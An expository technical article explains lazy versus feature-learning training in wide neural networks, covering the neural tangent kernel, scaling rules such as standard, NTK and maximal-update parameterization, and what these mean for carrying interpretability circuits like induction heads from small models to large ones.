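# Lazy and feature-learning training as networks get wider, and what it means for circuits

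## Wide networks, scaling rules and circuits

The width of a neural network is the number of units in each of its hidden layers. A very wide network can fit its training data in two ways. In lazy training, the hidden units keep computing nearly what they computed at their random starting point, and many tiny adjustments add up to the right output. In feature learning, training changes what the hidden units compute to reflect the structure of the data. Which one happens depends largely on how the initial weights and learning rate are scaled with the network's width. The distinction comes from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. It matters to interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs, because researchers often analyze a small model and hope that their findings also hold in a large one.

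### A two-layer network and one step of training

Most of the ideas fit into a network with a single hidden layer. It takes a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, passes it through $n$ hidden units and returns one number:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(h_i),\qquad h_i=w_i\cdot x.$$

Unit $i$ multiplies each input number by a separate weight and adds the products to get its preactivation, $h_i$. The vector $w_i$ holds these weights. The function $\phi$ makes the relation between input and output nonlinear. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit's activation is $\phi(h_i)$, and the network's output is the sum of all $n$ activations, each multiplied by an output weight $a_i$. Each round of weighted sums is a layer, so this network has two layers, and its width is $n$. A classifier has one such output, called a logit, for each possible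 answer, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. A language model has one logit for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next.

In the theory of wide networks, a network's features are the activations of its hidden layers, seen as functions of the input. Interpretability researchers use the word more narrowly. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve it for a structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour. The term "feature learning" refers to features in the broader sense.

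Training begins with initialization: a random draw for every weight, centred on zero, with a variance that sets how large the weights typically are. The network then processes an example whose correct answer is $y$, and a loss such as $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$ measures the error. A gradient step moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. With $e=f(x)-y$, the step for this network is

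$$a_i \leftarrow a_i-\eta\,e\,\phi(h_i),\qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i-\eta\,e\,a_i\,\phi'(h_i)\,x,$$

where $\phi'(h_i)$, for ReLU, is one if the unit is active and zero if it is not. The second formula shows that a hidden weight moves in proportion to the output weight that comes after it: where $a_i$ is small, $w_i$ hardly moves. The output, meanwhile, is a sum over $n$ units, so a given change in it can come from a few units that change a lot or from thousands that each change imperceptibly.

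Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient, and that the code contains the equations of motion. Training is still hard to understand because so many simple parts interact and the outcome depends in subtle ways on settings such as $\eta$.

### What "the same model, but wider" leaves open

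Suppose we widen the network above from 256 hidden units to 16,384, a factor of 64. The formula for $f$ doesn't specify the initial size of the weights or the learning rate. If $\eta$ stays the same, the first update of the output weights changes the output by $-\eta e\sum_i\phi(h_i)^2$. That sum now has 64 times as many terms, so for the same error the output jumps about 64 times as far, and training may well diverge. Dividing $\eta$ by 64 prevents the larger jump, but it also makes every hidden weight move less, and the hidden weights were already moving less because each $a_i$ is usually initialized smaller when there are more of them. We could instead lower the learning rate for only the output weights, or multiply the sum by a small constant so that all the weights must move further to produce the same output. Each of these options could reasonably be described as "the same model, but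 wider", but the resulting networks train differently.

A scaling rule, or parameterization, sets a network's initial weight sizes, multipliers and learning rates as functions of its width $n$. The learning rate, for instance, becomes a base value times some power of $n$. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) describes a parameterization as a rule for going from a network of a given size to a wider or deeper one. The three most important rules are standard parameterization (SP), NTK parameterization and maximal-update parameterization (μP). SP gives each weight an initial variance of one over the number of inputs to its unit and uses one learning rate for all layers. NTK parameterization is named after the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one input changes the output on another. Under this rule, the kernel stays fixed during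 training in the infinite-width limit. μP keeps the change in every layer's features from shrinking or blowing up as width grows.

Atanasov and his co-authors showed that the scaling rule can determine whether widening a network helps or hurts. They trained convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, for a few passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The width of such a network is its number of channels, and they started from 64. When they widened the network under NTK parameterization and left all other settings alone, the loss on unseen images got worse. When they widened it under μP, the loss improved. The width-64 network trained identically under both rules, so only the rule for widening can explain the difference. The experiment covered one small image task with short training, but it is enough to show that experiments on wider networks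 need to specify the scaling rule.

### Lazy training and feature learning

In the lazy regime, the network fits its data while its weights stay close to their initial values, and it behaves like its linear approximation around those values. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer network of the kind above, repeating an experiment that Lénaïc Chizat and co-authors published in 2019. The network had 200 hidden units and two-dimensional inputs, and was trained to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network with only three hidden units. The sum over hidden units was multiplied by $\alpha/n$. With $\alpha=30$, small changes in the weights had a large effect on the output, so the loss fell while the hidden weights stayed almost at their random initial values. The trained network therefore still computes with the features it had at initialization.

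In the feature-learning regime, also called rich, the hidden representations change enough to matter to the output. With $\alpha=0.1$, the same 200-unit network had to move its weights a long way to produce an output of the right size. The weights grew and their directions clustered around those of the teacher's three units, so some of the task's structure was visible in them. Theorists still disagree about exactly what counts as feature learning, but according to Simon and his co-authors, they agree that at minimum the activations on a given input must differ after training from what they were at initialization. Their analogy is a piece of metal, which springs back from a light load with its internal structure intact but deforms permanently under a heavy one.

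Both runs had the same width, so width alone does not make a network lazy, and a narrow network can be lazy too. Width affects training through the scaling rule, which may move a network further towards one regime as it gets wider.

### Circuits, and the example of the induction head

Current language models are mostly transformers, for which width is defined slightly differently. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for every token in its input, and each layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. The model's width is the length of this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives widths of hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The components that add to the vector are attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information from the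 vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones. Many heads work in parallel, each in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. MLPs sit between the attention layers and are applied to each token separately. In the original design, they are two-layer networks much like the one above, but with a vector as output.

A circuit is a subgraph of a network that carries out an identifiable computation behind some behaviour. Barez and colleagues define the nodes as components such as heads and MLPs, or the concept-like features inside them, and the edges as the paths along which information flows between nodes. An algorithm is the same computation described without naming particular neurons or heads.

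The best-known example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small attention-only transformers. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector at "sat" contains information about "cat". At the second "cat", a head in a later layer compares the current token with this added information, finds the match at "sat", and copies "sat" forward, which raises its logit. This later head is the induction head. The circuit consists of both heads and the connection between them, and its algorithm is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

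This circuit needs more than one attention layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the token to be copied and the later occurrence of its predecessor share no information at the start, so an earlier layer has to link them. The circuit applies the same rule to any two tokens rather than memorizing word pairs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) based a test on this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They fed models a sequence of random tokens, repeated it, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and also raised that token's logit.

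Behavioural tests cannot show whether two models do a task in the same way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which the early head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position in the text, and the later head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Both mechanisms produce the same text and follow the same algorithm when described broadly, but they pass different information between the two heads. To compare circuits across widths, researchers have to decide how much of this must match for two circuits to count as the same.

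### Why researchers work on small models

The simplest reason to study small models is that people can understand them. GPT-3 has 96 layers, with attention and MLPs alternating. Elhage and colleagues instead studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, hoping to find simple patterns that they could then look for in larger models. They could multiply out the weights of these small transformers and explain most of what the models do, but they acknowledged that they had not yet managed to do the same for MLPs.

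The other reason is the amount of work involved. To show that a head matters, researchers remove it and measure how much worse the model performs, then repeat this for each head. Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 such removals across 34 transformers, but could not complete them for their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) presents a method that is meant to avoid the search in the large model altogether. It starts from scores of how important each component of a small model is to a task, and learns which components of a larger model correspond to them. The method partly worked across two model families and six tasks. It worked best from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and less well across larger gaps in size and in the Qwen 2.5 family.

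Small models can already stand in reliably for large ones when engineers choose a learning rate. Under μP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width grows, so engineers can tune it on a cheap narrow model and reuse it on a wide one, whereas under SP the best value drifts. Simon and colleagues, who describe this practice, add that the theory behind it concerns very large widths and does not fully explain why it works so well at ordinary ones. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because two networks could share the same best learning rate and still have quite different internal structure.

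For circuits, the case rests more on analogy. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of a large model's in-context learning, meaning its growing accuracy as it gets further into a text. They had causal evidence for this in small attention-only models but mainly correlations in large ones, so they also argued from continuity. Models of every size with more than one layer improve abruptly early in training, and form induction heads as they do. If the mechanism changed somewhere between small and large models, they would have expected some of their measurements to show it, and none did. They also raised the best objection to this argument, which is that larger models have more heads and so more room for other ways of combining them. These other combinations could form at the same moment and, above some size, contribute more to in-context learning than induction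 heads do.

### From width 256 to width 16,384

Whether a circuit found in a model of width 256 should also be expected at width 16,384 depends on the scaling rule that connects the two models. Under some rules, the narrow model learns features while the wide one moves towards lazy training. The parts that training built in the narrow model may then never form in the wide one, even if both reach a low loss. If the rule instead keeps feature learning going at the same rate, the two models have a common limit, and we can ask how close each is to it and whether the circuit stabilizes as width increases.

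The evidence comes from three kinds of work. Theorems about infinite width isolate the effect of width, but they typically hold the data and the number of training steps fixed as the network grows, whereas Simon and colleagues note that the width of real models is far smaller than the size of their datasets. Experiments on small artificial tasks can vary one setting at a time and compare the learned algorithm with a known solution, but the tasks are very different from language. Studies of trained language models examine the systems people care about, but seldom change width alone. In the full-scale series that Olsson and colleagues examined, width was always 128 times the number of layers, so as width grew from 512 to 5,120, depth grew from 4 layers to 40. A circuit found at both ends of that range has persisted through changes in width, depth and head count, and if a circuit disappears,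 any of those changes could be the cause.

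## Lazy training: fitting the data without changing the features

### A network that behaves like its linear approximation

Put all of a network's weights into one long vector $\theta$, which starts training at $\theta_0$, and write the network's output on an input $x$ as $f(x;\theta)$. While $\theta$ stays near $\theta_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the output well:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

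The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ gives the sensitivity of the output at $x$ to each weight at initialization. The network's linearization uses these sensitivities to approximate the output when the weights are close to their initial values. It is linear in the weights, but it can depend on the input in complicated ways because the gradient does.

Any smooth network follows its linearization for the first few steps of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the two stay close until training stops. Consider a network with one training example and an error of size $|f-y|$. To remove the error, the weights have to travel a distance of about $|f-y|/\|\nabla f\|$. The gradient changes along the way, at a rate that depends on the second derivatives $\nabla^2 f$. Relative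 to its initial size, it changes by about

$$\kappa=|f-y|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2 f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

If $\kappa$ is much smaller than one, the network can fit the example before its gradient changes noticeably, so training is lazy. Chizat and colleagues prove a general version of this criterion for squared loss. Training can also be lazy when $\kappa$ is large.

### From one gradient step to kernel regression

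Suppose the network takes one gradient step on a single example $x'$, where its error is $e'=f(x')-y'$. Under squared loss, the weights change by $-\eta\,e'\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$. To first order, the output on any other input $x$ then changes by

$$\Delta f(x)\approx\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta=-\eta\,e'\,\Theta(x,x'),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). Where $\Theta(x,x')$ is large and positive, a step that raises the output at $x'$ also raises it at $x$. Where it is zero, training on $x'$ leaves the output at $x$ alone. For a step on $P$ training examples at once, the effects add up:

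$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\Theta(x,x_\mu)\,e_\mu.$$

This equation holds for any network that takes small enough steps. It is usually hard to solve, because the gradients depend on the weights and $\Theta$ therefore changes as training proceeds. In lazy training, the gradients stay close to their initial values, so $\Theta$ stays close to the initial kernel $\Theta_0$. Let $K$ be the $P\times P$ matrix of $\Theta_0$ between all pairs of training examples. The vector of training errors then follows a simple rule, $e_{t+1}=(I-\eta K)\,e_t$. Along each eigenvector of $K$, the error shrinks by a constant factor $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues are positive and the learning rate is small enough, every error goes to zero. Adding up the steps gives the trained network's output on a new input:

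$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_{\mu,\nu}\Theta_0(x,x_\mu)\,(K^{-1})_{\mu\nu}\,\big(y_\nu-f_0(x_\nu)\big).$$

Lazy training is kernel regression. The prediction at $x$ is the network's initial output plus a correction that weights the training examples by their similarity to $x$. The kernel $\Theta_0$ measures this similarity and depends only on the architecture and the random initial weights, so the labels don't affect it. Equivalently, the network performs linear regression, with the components of the initial gradient as fixed features and the changes in the weights as coefficients.

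In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derived the same solution for continuous training time, which gives the linearized network's output at any moment without running gradient descent. They also proved that, for squared loss, a fixed training set and a learning rate below a certain threshold, the gap between the real network and its linearization shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$ as the width $n$ grows, and that this bound holds throughout training. The proof requires the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel to be positive.

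### Many small changes that add up

A two-layer network shows how the output can change while the hidden units barely do. Write it as

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\phi(h_i),\qquad h_i=u_i\cdot x,$$

where every $v_i$ and every entry of $u_i$ is initially an independent normal draw with variance one, and $x$ has length one. This is the earlier two-layer network in NTK parameterization, with $a_i=v_i/\sqrt n$. The learning rate $\eta$ does not depend on $n$. One step on an example with error $e$ gives

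$$\Delta v_i=-\frac{\eta e}{\sqrt n}\,\phi(h_i),\qquad \Delta h_i=-\frac{\eta e}{\sqrt n}\,v_i\,\phi'(h_i).$$

Both changes are of order $n^{-1/2}$. Their first-order effect on the output is

$$\Delta f\approx-\eta e\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\phi(h_i)^2+v_i^2\,\phi'(h_i)^2\Big].$$

Each unit contributes only about $1/n$, because its own small change meets a second factor of $n^{-1/2}$ in front of the sum. But there are $n$ contributions, and they all have the same sign. For ReLU units, each of the two terms in the brackets averages one half, so $\Delta f\approx-\eta e$ in any wide network. With $\eta=1$, a single step removes nearly the whole error. For $\eta e=1$, and up to constants, the sizes are:

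| Width $n$ | Change in one hidden unit | Its contribution to the output | All $n$ contributions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.1 | about 0.01 | about 1 |
| 10,000 | about 0.01 | about 0.0001 | about 1 |

Gradient descent coordinates the contributions so that they add up. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel and leave a total of about $n^{-1/2}$. The number of steps needed to fit a fixed dataset does not grow with $n$, because the kernel approaches a fixed limit, so each unit's total movement also stays at order $n^{-1/2}$.

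The kernel is an average over units, so changes of opposite sign partly cancel and the kernel can change even less than the units do. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell as $n^{-1/2}$, while the change in the NTK fell at close to $1/n$. They also found that the gap between a network and its linearization grows with the size of the dataset and that extra width can offset this growth, so a width that is enough for lazy training on a few hundred images may be too small for a few million.

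### Lazy training at any width

Width produces laziness here because summing over many units makes the output very sensitive to coordinated changes in the weights. Anything else that makes the output more sensitive can have the same effect, including the output multiplier $\alpha$ in the earlier teacher experiment, which Chizat and colleagues analyzed for models in general. To change $\alpha f$ by one, the weights need to change $f$ by only $1/\alpha$, so they travel a distance of order $1/\alpha$, over which the gradient of $f$ hardly changes. Chizat and colleagues divided the loss by $\alpha^2$ to keep the speed of training the same for all $\alpha$. They proved that, over any fixed training time, the scaled model's output differs from that of its linearization by order $1/\alpha$. The theorem assumes that the model is smooth and that its initial output is zero, but it assumes nothing about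 the number of units.

The initial output needs to be zero because a large $\alpha$ would otherwise multiply the network's random initial output too, increasing the error that training has to remove. An experimenter can make the initial output zero by subtracting a frozen copy of the initial network, or by creating hidden units in pairs with identical input weights and opposite output weights.

Large initial weights have a similar effect. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight quadruples the output. With $L$ layers, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, which is equivalent to choosing $\alpha=c^L$. Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 50 hidden units on 1,000 examples from a three-unit teacher, with 100-dimensional inputs. As they increased the initial weights, the loss on new examples rose until it levelled off at the linearized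 model's loss.

The sizes of the layers relative to each other also matter. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, analyzed this in the smallest possible case, a single linear hidden unit with output $f(x)=a\,(w\cdot x)$. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weight, so the layer with small weights learns quickly and the layer with large weights learns slowly. If both layers have the same learning rate and the steps are very small, $a^2$ and $\|w\|^2$ change at exactly the same rate, and the difference

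$$\delta=a^2-\|w\|^2$$

keeps its initial value throughout training. When $\delta$ is negative, the hidden weights are the larger ones, and most of the learning happens in the output weight. When $\delta$ is positive, the hidden weights learn faster. Kunin and his co-authors call these initializations downstream and upstream.

In linear networks, a strong imbalance in either direction leads to lazy training, even if the overall scale is small. In ReLU networks, the direction of the imbalance matters. Kunin and colleagues repeated the teacher experiment with a small overall scale and varied only the balance between the layers. The hidden weights did not align with the teacher's directions after a downstream initialization, but aligned closely after an upstream one. This is probably because a ReLU unit, unlike a linear one, is active only on some inputs, and turning its weight vector changes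 which ones, which changes the kernel.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the linear case to many hidden units and outputs. For weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, their condition is $W_2^{\top}W_2-W_1W_1^{\top}=\lambda I$, so every direction in the hidden layer has the same imbalance. They solved the training dynamics exactly and found that the transition from rich to lazy training depends on architecture, overall scale and relative scale together. They showed that a very wide network nearly meets this condition when its initial weights follow standard parameterization.

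### The richness number

To compare networks of different widths, it helps to have a measure of feature learning that does not depend on width. For the two-layer network, change the factor in front of the sum:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma_0\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\phi(h_i).$$

To change the output by one, the hidden units now have to change by about $\gamma_0$ on average, whatever the width. We call $\gamma_0$ the network's richness. NTK parameterization uses a factor of $1/\sqrt n$ instead, which corresponds to $\gamma_0=1/\sqrt n$. Its richness is 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000, matching the unit changes in the table above. The two earlier runs of the 200-unit network, with multipliers of $30/n$ and $0.1/n$, had a richness of about 0.03 and 10, respectively.

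In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) define richness for deep networks in the same way. They start from μP, divide the output by a constant, and call training lazy when this constant is much smaller than one, rich when it is around one, and ultra-rich when it is much larger than one.

A toy model from their paper shows these ranges without changing the width. It is a chain of $L$ layers with one unit each, in which all the weights have the same value $w$. The weights start at $w=1$, the output is $(w^L-1)/\gamma_0$, and the target is one, so training has to end at $w=(1+\gamma_0)^{1/L}$. With two layers and $\gamma_0=0.01$, the weight moves from 1 to about 1.005, so the linear approximation is excellent. With $\gamma_0=100$, the weight has to grow to about 10, and the approximation fails.

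The learning rate has to change with $\gamma_0$. The NTK multiplies two gradients, each with a factor of $1/\gamma_0$, so in the lazy range the best learning rate is proportional to $\gamma_0^2$. In the ultra-rich range, it is proportional to $\gamma_0^{2/L}$. An experimenter who varied the richness at a fixed learning rate would find that some networks diverge and others hardly train, and could mistake this for an effect of richness itself.

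Atanasov and colleagues therefore varied both quantities in image models, including convolutional networks and transformers, with $\gamma_0$ ranging from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$. They trained on fresh or heavily altered images rather than repeating a small dataset. Given enough training, networks with large $\gamma_0$ were at least as accurate as those with $\gamma_0=1$, whereas earlier studies that repeated their data had found that very large values hurt performance. On new images, two lazy networks gave nearly identical outputs, and two rich networks largely agreed by the end of training, but lazy and rich networks differed substantially from each other. Changing the regime can therefore change which function a network learns, as well as how it computes that function.

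### Slow learning, failed learning and small weight changes

Lazy networks do not necessarily learn slowly. When the learning rate suits the output scale, the time a lazy network takes to fit its data depends on neither the width nor the scale. In experiments by Atanasov and his co-authors, the ultra-rich networks learned slowest. Their loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, sometimes in several steps, though their hidden representations were already aligning with the task during the first plateau. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in which a rich and a lazy network both learned XOR, the task of deciding whether exactly one of two conditions holds. The rich network started learning slightly later.

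Any network will match its linearization if training stops before the loss has fallen much. So to establish that training was lazy, a researcher has to show that the network learned the task while its gradients stayed almost the same.

A lazy network can still learn to classify new images well. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) compared the two regimes on image sets reduced to 10,000 training examples and two classes. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, usually made fewer errors on new images in the lazy regime, whether the images were handwritten digits, letters, clothing or the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10. Which regime is more accurate therefore depends on the architecture and the data, and a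 low test error is not enough to tell which regime a network was trained in.

However, making a network lazy can greatly reduce its accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard convolutional networks on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. One of them, VGG-11, reached 89.7% accuracy on new images with ordinary training and 61.7% when they made it lazy with $\alpha=10^7$. The other, a ResNet, fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. The lazy versions also fit their training data poorly, with training accuracies of 61.0% and 55.0%. In a related experiment with VGG-11, they traced the poor fit to a badly conditioned linear problem. Some eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are so much smaller than others that the corresponding errors hardly shrink in any practical amount of training. In theory, a lazy network can eventually fit its data, but this may take a very long time.

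Small changes in individual weights do not prove that training is lazy either. In a deep network of width 10,000, a unit in the second hidden layer adds up 10,000 activations of order one, each with a weight of about 0.01. Suppose training changes each weight by only 0.0001, or one percent. If the changes line up with the activations, they change the unit's preactivation by about one, which is as large as its initial value. The features can therefore change substantially while the weights look almost the same as before training. Training is lazy only if the combined effect of the weight changes on each hidden unit is also small.

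### Measuring laziness in a trained network

One common method is to compute the NTK before and after training. Geiger and colleagues used the relative change

$$\frac{\|\Theta_{\text{end}}-\Theta_0\|}{\|\Theta_0\|},$$

where the norm adds up the squared kernel values over all pairs of test inputs. They trained networks of many widths with an extra output multiplier $\alpha$ that ranged over 11 orders of magnitude. Plotted against $\alpha\sqrt n$, the results for different widths fell on the same curve. In the notation used here, $\alpha\sqrt n$ equals $1/\gamma_0$, so these results support the use of a single number for richness. The boundary between the regimes lay where the change in the kernel was about as large as the initial kernel. They also found that kernel regression with the NTK from the end of training generalized about as well as the trained network itself. The final kernel had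 therefore captured most of what the network had learned about similarity between images.

The relative change does not distinguish between a kernel that grows and one that changes shape. If every kernel value doubles, the relative change is one, although the network still treats the same inputs as similar. Kunin and colleagues avoid this by using the kernel distance

$$S=1-\frac{\langle K_0,K_{\text{end}}\rangle}{\|K_0\|\,\|K_{\text{end}}\|},$$

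which ignores overall size. It is near zero in the lazy regime and clearly above zero in the rich one. Since growth also matters to training speed, it makes sense to report both numbers.

Circuit researchers want to know what a network's hidden layers compute. The feature kernel, the matrix of inner products between a layer's activations on different inputs, shows this more directly than the NTK, which describes how the network learns. Dominé and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear network, the NTK is the sum of the feature kernel and a part that depends on the output weights. If the output weights are very large, the NTK can stay nearly constant even when the feature kernel changes completely. For example, suppose the single unit $f(x)=a\,(w\cdot x)$ starts with $a=10$ and $w=(0.1,\,0)$ and is trained to output the second input coordinate. The vector $w$ turns to about $(0,\,0.1)$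 while $a$ stays near 10. The NTK, $a^2\,x\cdot x'+(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')$, barely changes, so training is lazy by the definition above. Yet the hidden unit used to respond to the first coordinate and now responds to the second. The usual claim that lazy networks keep their features is reliable for wide networks in NTK parameterization, but it can fail when the layers are this unbalanced.

For ReLU networks, Chizat and colleagues used a simpler check. They measured the share of units that were active on the same inputs before and after training. This share averaged 100% in the widened lazy networks described above.

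The result of comparing activations depends on the similarity measure. In *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026), several standard measures rated a rich and a lazy network as almost identical, but a measure based on the internal geometry of their representations told them apart. A high similarity score between two hidden layers is thus weak evidence that they learned in the same way. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that two categories, lazy and rich, are too few, and proposes measuring how well training separates the groups of activations that belong to different classes.

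The most direct test is to train the linearization alongside the real network and compare their outputs. Lee and colleagues found close agreement for a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 images, and for a convolutional network with 1,024 channels, trained on all of CIFAR-10. For the convolutional network, they trained the linearized model by gradient descent because the exact formula would have required a kernel matrix with 500,000 rows, one for each combination of 50,000 images and ten outputs. The test is less clear-cut for classifiers that train on probabilities, as language models do. Some of their logits keep growing late in training, and if the two models already differ by then, the gap widens.

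All these methods compare a network with its starting point, which need not be random. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on a narrower task, is close to linear in the weights. A fine-tuned model could therefore count as lazy relative to its starting weights, even though it relies on features and circuits formed during its original training.

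## How the scaling rule decides what happens as width grows

A network in NTK parameterization gets lazier as it widens because its output sum is multiplied by $1/\sqrt n$ while its learning rate stays fixed. Other combinations of multipliers, initial weights and learning rates lead to other limits. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) placed these combinations in a single family and worked out which ones still learn features at infinite width. Standard parameterization (SP), the default in common software, does not learn features in that limit.

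### The abc family

The family covers fully connected networks in which every hidden layer has width $n$. Each weight matrix $W$ is the product of a fixed multiplier and a matrix $w$ of trainable weights, and a scaling rule consists of three kinds of exponent:

- $W=n^{-a}w$, so $a$ sets the multiplier.
- Each entry of $w$ starts as a normal draw with standard deviation $n^{-b}$.
- The learning rate is $\eta\,n^{-c}$, where $\eta$ does not depend on width.

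Every layer has its own $a$ and $b$, but all layers share $c$. Yang and Hu call this kind of rule an abc-parametrization. In the table below, input weights connect the input to the first hidden layer, hidden weights connect one hidden layer to the next, and output weights connect the last hidden layer to the output. Mean-field parameterization is an older rule for networks with one hidden layer, which have no hidden weights.

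| Exponent | SP | NTK | Mean-field | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, input weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| $a$, hidden weights | 0 | 1/2 | – | 0 |
| $a$, output weights | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $b$, input weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $b$, hidden weights | 1/2 | 0 | – | 1/2 |
| $b$, output weights | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $c$, learning rate | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In practice, SP is usually used with $c=0$, a learning rate that doesn't depend on width. The table gives $c=1$ because training diverges at large width with any smaller $c$, as the derivation below shows.

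The exponents are hard to compare directly, because the multiplier acts twice during training. It scales the gradient of $w$, and it also scales the effect of each change in $w$ on $W$. The entries of $W$ therefore start at size $n^{-(a+b)}$ and move with an effective learning rate of $\eta\,n^{-(c+2a)}$. In these terms, and leaving out constants, the rules look like this:

| Weights | SP | NTK | μP |
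|---|---|---|---|
| Input: initial size | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| Input: learning rate | $1/n$ | $1$ | $n$ |
| Hidden: initial size | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Hidden: learning rate | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1$ |
| Output: initial size | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $1/n$ |
| Output: learning rate | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

SP and NTK parameterization start from the same weights and differ only in how fast the input weights learn. μP starts with smaller output weights and gives all the weights below them a higher learning rate. Mean-field parameterization has the same effective sizes as μP, so for one hidden layer the two are the same rule in different notation.

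### Why standard parameterization becomes lazy

The derivation needs a matrix between two wide layers, so take a network with two hidden layers. Let $z_j$ be the activations of the first hidden layer, and let

$$h_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}W_{ij}\,z_j,\qquad f=\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\phi(h_i).$$

Under SP, the weights $W_{ij}$ and $v_i$ have size $n^{-1/2}$, and $z_j$ and $h_i$ are of order one. The initial output is a sum of $n$ terms of size $n^{-1/2}$ with random signs. These terms mostly cancel, so the output is also of order one.

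Now take one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on an example with error $e$, using the same learning rate $\eta$ for every layer. Each output weight changes by $-\eta e\,\phi(h_i)$, which changes the output by

$$-\eta e\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(h_i)^2.$$

These $n$ terms all have the same sign, so their sum is of order $\eta e n$. For the output to stay bounded as the network widens, $\eta$ can be at most of order $1/n$, so we write $\eta=\eta_0/n$.

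With this learning rate, each hidden weight changes by $-(\eta_0/n)\,e\,v_i\,\phi'(h_i)\,z_j$. Adding up the effects of all $n$ incoming weights on unit $i$ gives

$$\Delta h_i=-\eta_0\,e\,v_i\,\phi'(h_i)\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}z_j^2.$$

The average at the end is of order one, so $\Delta h_i$ has the same size as $v_i$, which is $n^{-1/2}$. Up to constants, a hidden unit changes by 1/16 at width 256 and by 1/128 at width 16,384. The network still learns through the lazy mechanism described above, in which many small changes add up. The changes in the $h_i$ reach the output through the weights $v_i$ and together contribute an amount proportional to $\sum_i v_i^2\,\phi'(h_i)^2$, which is of order one.

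Slowing down only the output weights does not save feature learning. Yang and Hu ran the same calculation for a linear network in which only the middle matrix learns, and the learning rate still had to be of order $1/n$. A larger rate, such as $n^{-1/2}$, would change the hidden units by order one but the output by order $\sqrt n$. The output changes this much because the step aligns the changes in the hidden units with the output weights. Before the step, the output weights are independent of the features, so the products $v_i\,\phi(h_i)$ have random signs. The step moves each $h_i$ in proportion to its own $v_i$, so the products $v_i\,\Delta h_i$ all have the same sign, and their sum is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt n$ than it would be with random signs.

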